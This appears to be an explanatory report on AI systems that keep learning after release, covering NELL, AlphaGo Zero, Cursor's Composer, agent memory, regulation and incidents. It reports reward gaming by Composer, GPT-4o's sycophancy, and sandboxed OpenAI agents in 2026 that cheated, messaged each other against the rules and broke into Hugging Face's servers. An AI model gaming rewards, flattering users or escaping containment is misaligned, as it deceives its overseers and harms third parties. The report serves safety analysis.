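NELL made a mistake of this kind with baked goods, according to an account on the blog Moral Machines (2010). It classified pies, breads and cakes accurately at first, but then labeled "Internet cookies" a baked good. Because one sentence mentioned deleting Internet cookies and another mentioned deleting files, it then classified files as probably baked goods too. No constraint blocked the error, apparently because NELL had learned too little about either baked goods or the internet.

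Carlson and colleagues trace a similar error, "persistent cookies", to NELL's correct classification of cookies as baked goods. The pattern learner then picked up "X are enabled in" from web pages about browsers as a sign of a baked good, and used it to find "persistent cookies". The spelling classifier gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so both components supported the phrase and NELL promoted it.

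The designers had wanted components whose errors were unrelated, and these two used different evidence, much as the two classifiers do in co-training. But both had learned from the same belief about cookies. Retraining every component on one shared store of beliefs gives them errors in common, even if they had none in common at the start.

### The first 67 days

NELL completed 66 rounds in 67 days and promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run to estimate precision, the share of promoted beliefs that were correct. The last column shows their estimates applied to all the promoted beliefs.

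| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Implied number of wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

The overall figure of 74% doesn't show this decline. With 100 beliefs per estimate, the margin of error is up to 10 points, which is too small to explain a fall of 33 points. Carlson and colleagues attribute the decline to NELL finding the easiest facts first and to its mistakes leading to more mistakes. The record doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would have required a second copy of NELL whose errors someone corrected as it ran.

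The errors were also unevenly spread. In a closer check of 14 categories and relations, most had a precision above 90%, and all 75 sampled record labels were correct. For card games, precision fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, while the number of promotions rose from 552 in the middle third of the run to 2,472 in the last. Casino spam had led NELL to accept strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Counting new beliefs would have made card games look like one of NELL's most productive categories.

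### How much people corrected

Carlson and colleagues planned for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, but during the first 67 days people did little except approve or reject the rule learner's rules, and nobody corrected individual beliefs. Reviewing each batch took a few minutes, and people approved 92% of the rules.

In June 2010 the researchers started to scan each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks, according to the account on Moral Machines, and to correct blatant errors. For the original 178 categories and relations, that comes to about 15 hours a fortnight, well above the planned amount. (Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a profile of the project, puts it at "a few minutes" every two weeks, which may mean minutes per category.)

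*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) covers the longer period. Over NELL's first 802 rounds, people marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong, an average of 1,467 a month. Team members did most of this in the first two years. Later, most corrections came from visitors to the website and followers of NELL's Twitter account. By then NELL could also delete beliefs it had lost confidence in.

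In July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million of them, about 3%, with high confidence. A belief qualified as high-confidence if one component gave it at least 90% confidence or several components proposed it independently, which is close to the old rule for promotion. The 242,453 beliefs of 2010 should therefore be compared with the 3.81 million, since the other 113 million were closer to candidate beliefs.

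### Did NELL get better?

Mitchell and colleagues tested this by recreating NELL as it had been at 12 points up to November 2016. Each version ranked its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations, and people judged a sample of about 11,000 of these predictions. Later versions generally did better. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a version ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, so they can't be compared with the precision figures from 2010.

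This is good evidence that the whole project improved, but weaker evidence that NELL improved by learning from itself. Over the same years, the researchers added components, including one that classified images and one that searched the web for evidence about particular names. They also enlarged the set of tasks and used tens of thousands of human corrections in training. The test excluded predictions that people had already corrected, but the components had still learned from those corrections, and no copy of NELL ran without them for comparison.

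Precision was above 95% for rivers and body parts but still well below 50% for authors in machine learning. Many of the false entries were computer scientists from other fields, and NELL had no neighbouring category, such as authors on human-computer interaction, to rule them out. After NELL ran out of real planets, it kept looking and proposed "asteroid ida". It also learned, with high confidence, that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one.

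### Estimating accuracy without answers

People can check only a tiny fraction of 117 million beliefs. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, therefore asked whether the components' agreement with one another could show how accurate they were. Two classifiers that answer yes or no agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are wrong together at a rate e₁₂, then

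agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If the errors are independent, e₁₂ is e₁ × e₂. Three classifiers then give three agreement rates, which anyone can measure without labels, and three unknown error rates. Suppose the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of names. If every classifier does better than chance, the only error rates that fit are 10%, 20% and 30%. Without that condition, 90%, 80% and 70% would fit equally well.

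The calculation underestimates error rates when classifiers share mistakes, because it counts their agreement on those mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Suppose all three classifiers get the same 10% of names wrong, and each also gets a random tenth of the remaining names wrong. Each is then wrong on 19% of names, but any two agree on 83.8%, which gives an estimated error rate of only about 9%.

If the classifiers' errors can be dependent, there are more unknowns than equations. Three classifiers have seven error rates, including the rates at which they err together, but only four agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as independent as possible. This doesn't help in the example, because three classifiers that each erred independently on 9% of names would produce the same agreement rates. Their method would choose that solution, and no amount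 of unlabelled data would reveal the mistake.

The method did well on real data. Platanios and colleagues report estimates within a few points of the true accuracy in two quite different fields, and Mitchell and colleagues report an average deviation of less than one point for 15 of NELL's categories. Errors shared by all the components therefore can't have been a large problem in those categories. But the researchers needed labelled answers to learn this, and a developer without labels can't tell whether a new category is more like rivers or baked goods.

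A follow-up paper, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), adds logical constraints between categories. If the classifiers unanimously call something both a city and a bird, at least one of those labels must be wrong. These constraints bring in a little outside knowledge, since a person decided which categories can't overlap. As of 2018, NELL still did not use any of these methods to monitor itself. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a system learning alone can detect only whether it is consistent, not whether it is correct.

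### A referee for every game

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned starting from random play, without any human games. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability or that have turned out well so far. This search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate of who will win closer to the actual result. The program uses the updated network in the next games.

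AlphaGo Zero is partly self-trained, like the other systems, because its network learns from labels generated by its own search. But the search stayed far stronger than the network alone. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. By contrast, in Song and colleagues' experiments with language models, the benefit of self-checking almost disappeared within two or three rounds.

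The game results were not quite independent of the program's own judgment, because it resigned when its search rated a position as hopeless. An overly pessimistic network could therefore have recorded a loss in a game it might have won. To guard against this, Silver and colleagues had the program play a tenth of its games to the end without resigning, and measured how often it would have resigned wrongly.

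After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

### The match before promotion

AlphaGo Zero had a gate inside its practice loop. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the network then generating the practice games, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Training continued from the new network either way, so the gate controlled only which network generated the practice data.

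The match is a statistical test like those in the theory of release gates, and simple arithmetic shows how strict it is.

| True chance of beating the incumbent in one game | Chance of passing the 400-game match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

Each match uses new games, so the learner can't exploit luck from earlier tests. It could still specialise in beating the incumbent without getting stronger against other opponents. The match also delays most small improvements. A slightly better network keeps training, and a later version passes easily once several small gains have added up.

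The gate required fairly few extra games. A three-day run of 700,000 training steps would have included about 700 matches, or 280,000 games, adding about 6% to the 4.9 million practice games. A less visible drawback is that an older, weaker network keeps generating the practice games while a better one has yet to pass the gate.

### Training without the match

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped the gate. It keeps a single network, updates it continuously and always generates games with the latest weights (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

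That result shows that superhuman play did not require the gate, but not that removing the gate helped. AlphaZero had also practised on about 21 million games, more than four times as many. A fair test would train two otherwise identical programs on the same number of games, one with the gate and one without.

Minigo, an open Go project, also began without a gate. Its log, *Results*, records a first run in November 2017 that used the small 9×9 board and did not evaluate new networks. After two weeks, the program played at the level of a competent amateur, judging by its games against people of various strengths. The developers mainly wanted to confirm that their software worked, and they had no gated run to compare this one with.

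### Why a weak version did little harm

Without the match, a bad update immediately starts generating practice games, some of which will be poor. The rules still determine the correct winner of every game that is played out, and the search usually still finds better moves than the network proposes. The next round of training therefore has correct results to learn from and can undo the damage. NELL, by contrast, treated each false belief it promoted as a correct example in the next round, and nobody was correcting such beliefs until June 2010.

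The Go programs also had no users during training. Ten hours into its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move that it later gave up. It learned ladders only much later in training, although human beginners meet these capturing sequences early on. Neither weakness mattered, because the versions that played the important matches had finished training and no longer changed. If a Go school had put the latest network online as a teacher, its students would have learned the weak corner move, so the school would have needed a release gate even though the training did not.

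## Deployed products and medical devices that are updated after release

The Go programs finished training before anyone relied on them, but most commercial products change while people are using them. Developers often finish testing a new version after releasing it, because no offline test reproduces everything users do.

### Release in stages

Staged release limits how many people encounter a fault that the release gate missed. The usual steps are:

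1. Shadow running. The service sends real requests to both versions, but users see only the incumbent's answers. Developers compare the two sets of answers.
2. Release to a small share. The candidate answers perhaps 1% of requests while developers watch for errors and complaints.
3. Randomised comparison, or A/B test. The service assigns users to the candidate or the incumbent by lot. Only chance separates the two groups, so a clear difference in their results must come from the version.
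4. Full release. The candidate becomes the incumbent, and the developers keep the old version ready.
5. Rollback. If a fault appears at any stage, the service returns to the old version.

Every stage after shadow running exposes some users to the candidate version. Suppose a service answers one million requests a day, and a candidate has passed its gate despite a fault that spoils one answer in 1,000.

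| Stage | Requests the candidate answers each day | Faulty answers that reach users each day |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0 | 0 |
| Release to 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Comparison with an even split | 500,000 | 500 |
| Full release | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Ten faulty answers a day are also hard to notice. If 5% of answers draw a complaint even without the fault, and every faulty answer adds another, daily complaints in the 1% group rise from about 500 to 510. Chance alone moves that number by about 22 from day to day. The rise would take about 19 days to reach two standard errors, and by then users would have received 190 faulty answers. Splitting users evenly between the old and new versions would usually reveal the fault within a day, after about 500 faulty answers. A crash or a page of gibberish shows up in minutes at any stage, but a rare, subtle fault can easily go undetected in a short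 trial on 1% of users.

Shadow running has a different weakness because users never see the candidate's answers and so can't react to them. In a conversation, the user's next message responds to the incumbent's answer, so developers can compare the versions fairly for only one turn. They also can't let a shadow agent send a payment or edit a customer's files. To find out whether people accept the candidate's work, developers have to show it to them.

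Rolling back an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, stops new faulty answers but can't take back those already given. If a product trains on its users' reactions, the data collected while the faulty version was in service may also go into the next candidate.

### Users as the practice environment

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two models on its users' behaviour. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

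Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

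This form of reinforcement learning requires suggestions from the model being updated. After each update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor releases the new version to collect users' reactions to it. At the time of Jain's account, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain mentions no test before each release.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the improvement came from fewer unwanted suggestions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of correctness, since a programmer can accept a line that turns out to be wrong.

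RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system, built with the RLinf training software, that adds an A/B test at the end. The new model goes into production only if its acceptance rate beats the original's. But users help to train the new model before that test, because the system puts each updated version back into the coding agent to collect more of their reactions.

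### A new version every five hours

Cursor's larger model, Composer, writes and edits code as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It releases the updated model only if there is no significant drop on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.

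Training uses real sessions because a simulated environment can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer's behavior. A model of the user would introduce its own errors.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, its code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

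A five-hour cycle leaves little time for testing. It also allows about 33 versions a week, which lets small losses add up unnoticed. If each version were 0.2 points less accurate than the last, accuracy would fall by 6.6 points in a week. No single comparison would reveal the loss, because on a suite of 1,000 tasks chance alone can easily produce a difference of a point or more. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as its predecessor would expose the decline.

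A long review before each release would delay the improvement and also make the training worse, because the model would be learning from an older version's data. Jackson and colleagues explain that such training is harder and makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

### Two rewards that Composer exploited

Cursor's Composer model often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Training made Composer's other unsuccessful responses to hard tasks less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so Composer learned to produce them when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor removed this incentive by counting invalid calls as failures.

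The other exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Tab's simpler reward shows how this can happen, since doing nothing earns zero and a risky suggestion earns less than zero on average. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was editing less.

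Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when it doesn't do their work. This argument is persuasive for faults users can see, but much weaker for a security hole in code that otherwise works. The user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so the model is rewarded for it. Even visible faults have to reach some users before complaints can correct them.

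Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge finished work rather than single edits. It is also exploring versions of its model specialised for particular organisations. Each would have fewer users to reveal its faults, and a test of the general model wouldn't cover what the specialised one had learned.

A slower arrangement keeps live use and training further apart. Cognition, another company that makes coding tools, says it learned from use of its product that its agent lacked efficient tools for finding definitions and references in code. The company added those tools to both the product and its training setup, then retrained the model. The developers learned from live use what the model needed to practise, without users having to supply each reward.

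### Agents that revise their own memory

Other products leave the model's weights unchanged and let the agent keep notes. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes coding agents that save facts about a software project for later agents to use. Each memory cites the lines of code that support it, and an agent is supposed to check those lines before using the memory. Its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version if the lines contradict the memory, and to save the memory again with a new date if they support it. In the public preview that GitHub (2026) announced six days later, memories expire after 28 days.

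To test the check, GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. But these are the easiest errors for such a check to find. GitHub's own example of a useful memory is that a version number must match in three files. An agent can confirm from the cited lines that the numbers match today, but not that they have to, so the check would miss a coincidence recorded as a rule.

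In an A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on automated review comments rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub says both differences are far too large to be due to chance. However, the merge rate measures acceptance more directly than correctness, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

People mostly control these memories after the agent has written them. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) reports that memory was optional in January 2026 and on by default for individual subscribers by March. Project owners can review and delete entries at any time. GitHub's *Copilot memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt that now shows whether a new entry will apply only to the user or to everyone on the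 project. Project administrators can also switch the feature off, which keeps the stored facts but stops agents from reading them.

Anthropic's version, called dreaming, comes closer to a release gate. It is a scheduled process in which a model reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises the agent's memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can let the process update the memory automatically or review the changes first. According to *Dreams*, Anthropic's technical documentation, the process reads the existing memory and up to 100 sessions, then writes a separate new memory with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced, leaving the original unchanged. The developer inspects the result and either attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

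The old memory is thus the version in use, and the new one is a candidate to replace it. The developer still has to compare them by running the agent on the same tasks with each memory. Reading the new memory may reveal a false entry, but it won't show that the agent now does worse at some task because a useful note has disappeared. Anthropic reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests of dreaming. A sixfold rise is possible only if the starting rate was below 17%, so we can infer little from it about agents that already work well.

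Warp, which makes a command-line tool for programmers, requires a person to approve every change. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes an agent that sorts reports of software problems by following instructions in a file. A second agent runs on a schedule, reads people's comments on the first agent's work and proposes a small edit to the file. In one case, the first agent had left off a label that tells contributors they can start planning a fix. A maintainer explained why the label belonged there, the second agent proposed a new instruction, and a person reviewed and merged it.

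Warp advises developers to assume that some feedback will be wrong. It recommends limiting whose comments count, giving the agent enough context to question them, and having a person check either the feedback or the final edit. An edit of one or two sentences is easy to read, but the reviewer sees only the case that prompted it, not the hundreds of other reports it will affect. An instruction added to fix one missing label might also put that label on many reports that shouldn't have it.

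### Do tests expire?

These products already mix practice with serving, and researchers disagree about how much further developers should go. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing relies on frozen weights. A frozen model's test results apply to the model users get until the next version replaces it, but if the weights change with every interaction, the results soon stop applying to the model in use.

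In the essay's hypothetical example, a coding assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, so it refuses less often. The results of the original test of its refusals are then no longer valid, even though nobody attacked the assistant.

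Testing the system continually wouldn't necessarily help, because it could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Developers can avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off. But they would then have to repeat the test often, and for every user whose version has learned something different.

The same essay gives the case against freezing. An assistant trained in January knows nothing about a software library released in March. It can't learn a team's conventions, and it makes the same mistake after a hundred corrections, so the frozen version is not the safe choice for a user who keeps getting that mistake.

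Whether to review updates before release or release them immediately depends on how bad the errors are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a known mistake affects 100 people a day and that nine updates in ten would correct it harmlessly. The tenth introduces a fault that affects 1,000 people a day until it is rolled back two days later. Reviewing every update for ten days prolongs the old mistake for an average of 900 people per update, while releasing immediately exposes an average of 200 people to a new fault. Review is therefore worth the delay only if a new fault harms each person at least 4.5 times as much as the old mistake. A leaked password or a wrong dose of medicine could easily be that harmful, though an unwanted code suggestion probably isn't.

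Part of the dispute disappears if what the system learns is released in versions. Composer trains on live use, but all its users get the same weights, and each version goes through tests before release. Its evaluations remain valid, but only for about five hours, and some tests, such as having experts search for dangerous capabilities, take far longer than that.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also draws too sharp a line between weights and memory. It is not concerned about memory because a developer can delete a harmful document but doesn't know how to remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to prefer memory, but memory can change behaviour just as much. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points while its weights stayed the same.

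*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a sequence on the forum LessWrong, instead judges the risk by whether people can read what the system has learned and whether there is a limit on how far it can move from the version that evaluators tested. The danger is greatest when the learning is unreadable and unlimited. Even readable memories make testing harder, because an agent that has worked for months has a chain of connected experiences, and evaluators can't easily invent a realistic one before release. A data filter is also easier to evade, since an attacker can present harmful lessons one at a time instead of in a single dataset that someone checks as a whole.

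The LessWrong post also describes benefits. Notes in plain language let a monitor inspect what an agent has retained, and developers could retrain an agent soon after it misbehaves in a new situation. The post suggests that companies may keep agents with unlimited learning mostly in-house and release frequent, tested snapshots to the public, which would separate practice from serving. It says this arrangement would probably not last if openly available agents with unlimited learning turned out to be much more capable.

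Salesforce recommends adapting more cautiously, by keeping the model's weights frozen and improving the software around it. Developers observe failures, diagnose them and test proposed changes in simulation, with people involved, before deploying any. This addresses the complaint about repeated mistakes when a written instruction or a new tool can correct them, but not when the model lacks a skill that no instruction can supply.

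### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as its state at release. They distinguish three ways a system can learn after release: accumulating information within one conversation, storing it between conversations, and changing its own parameters. They consider testing after every change ideal, but impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user.

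Their alternative starts with a sandbox in which many copies of the system go through long simulated histories. Some histories follow a script, some use simulated users who respond to the system, and some let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals the evaluators pause learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do, which shows how different experiences affect the system.

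Developers can use the same records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. The monitor takes the copy's current state and next inputs and estimates, for example, the chance that the copy's refusal rate will fall below a limit. If the monitor forecasts a problem, or the copy becomes hard to predict, developers can intervene before the copy misbehaves.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles. First, small differences in experience may grow until forecasts fail, as happens with the weather. Second, the system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the harmful one might never appear in the sandbox. One bad history is enough to prove that the harmful pattern exists, but good histories can't rule it out, however many there are.

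If 1,000 independent simulated histories all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such histories end badly. In a product with one million copies that each learn separately, up to about 3,000 could still have histories that end badly. The calculation also assumes that simulated users resemble real ones. Cursor trains on live sessions to avoid that assumption. Nor does the calculation account for someone deliberately searching for a harmful history.

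No experiment has yet tested the proposal. Its most practical suggestions are that developers let a system learn only as far ahead as they can predict its behaviour, then make it wait for another check, and that they add an automatic switch to pause or reverse learning when predictions fail.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators faced this problem before most software companies did. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could come to differ from the version the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. But if every retraining needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known errors in place.

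The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. The agency first issued final guidance in December 2024, and its current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should have three parts, according to slides from the FDA:

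- A description of modifications, which lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them.
- An impact assessment, which weighs their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its acceptance criteria, needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but it rests on a provision of US law. The plan acts as a release gate whose tests the FDA approves before the update exists, so the manufacturer can't relax the standard after a disappointing result.

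One of these updates involved Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to reach the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show, before deployment, that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

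The comparison with the previous version limits the loss in any one update, and the original targets set a minimum that no later version may fall below, even if small losses add up over many updates. Composer's frequent releases could use both checks.

Most manufacturers of AI devices haven't adopted such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that 28 (16.7%) had one, including 15 in radiology. The FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December of that year, so later figures may be higher. The count doesn't show how many manufacturers have used their plans, or whether patients were better off with the updated devices.

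### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has rules for systems that keep learning after release, but only those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it receives later. For example, a hiring system might learn from the performance of the people a company employs. If it wrongly ranks one group low, the company hires few people from that group, so the system gets little evidence that it was wrong. Developers must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any that remain.

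The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system and its performance if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

This is easier to apply to planned retraining than to open-ended learning, because nobody can list beforehand everything that users will teach a system. A provider could instead set limits, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, and stop the learning if the system crosses one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar approach for AI systems in general, in which a system is automatically re-evaluated if it moves more than a set distance from the tested version. The Act requires a detailed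 description of the planned changes but doesn't set a numerical limit on how much a system may change.

Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. General coding assistants are not among the listed uses, so products such as Composer, which retrain on data from their users several times a day, will normally remain outside these rules even after 2028.

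## Incident reports: when a bad update or a practising system reached the outside world

Published incident reports describe two kinds of failure. In some, users received a product that had learned to behave badly. In others, all from 2026, models in training or under test acted on other organisations' computers from environments that were supposed to be closed.

### Tay learns in public

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 with no release gate between what it learned from users and what it posted. Fortune (2016) reported at launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

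Tay is a less clear case of bad learning than its reputation suggests. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), Microsoft found that Tay would repeat a message if a user told it to "repeat after me". Repeating a message requires no learning, so testing the command before launch might have prevented those posts, while reviewing what Tay had learned would not have.

### The GPT-4o update

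OpenAI trained each update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, away from users, a separation that Tay lacked. OpenAI also tested each update before release. Even so, an update in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as tailoring answers to look better to the people who judge them, without improving the answers.

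OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI tests many small changes independently and then combines them into one candidate. The candidate behind this update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

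The candidate then went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
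- Experts talked to the model at length. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released an update that had good scores even though a few testers were uneasy about it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the candidate model had just trained on ratings of the same kind. A model that has learned to please raters will do well when raters judge it, so a larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour.

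The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither account includes an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

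OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with deception, reliability, invented facts or personality can now block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Blocking launches based on testers' impressions will presumably also delay some good updates. How many depends on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless changes, a figure OpenAI's accounts don't include.

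In a later case, the failures did not reach the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, since a series of actions may break a rule that no single action appears to break.

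### The break-in at Hugging Face

No release gate could have protected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because the model that did most of the damage there in July 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each copy of a model worked as an agent in its own sandbox. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the sandboxes were not closed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by researchers from two outside organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

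According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The test gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR found that many agents were working on impossible tasks.

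The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to get past this check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer didn't check their method.

Some of this behaviour began during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that training had reinforced the probing. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common.

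Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it had the affected service repaired without knowing how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models.

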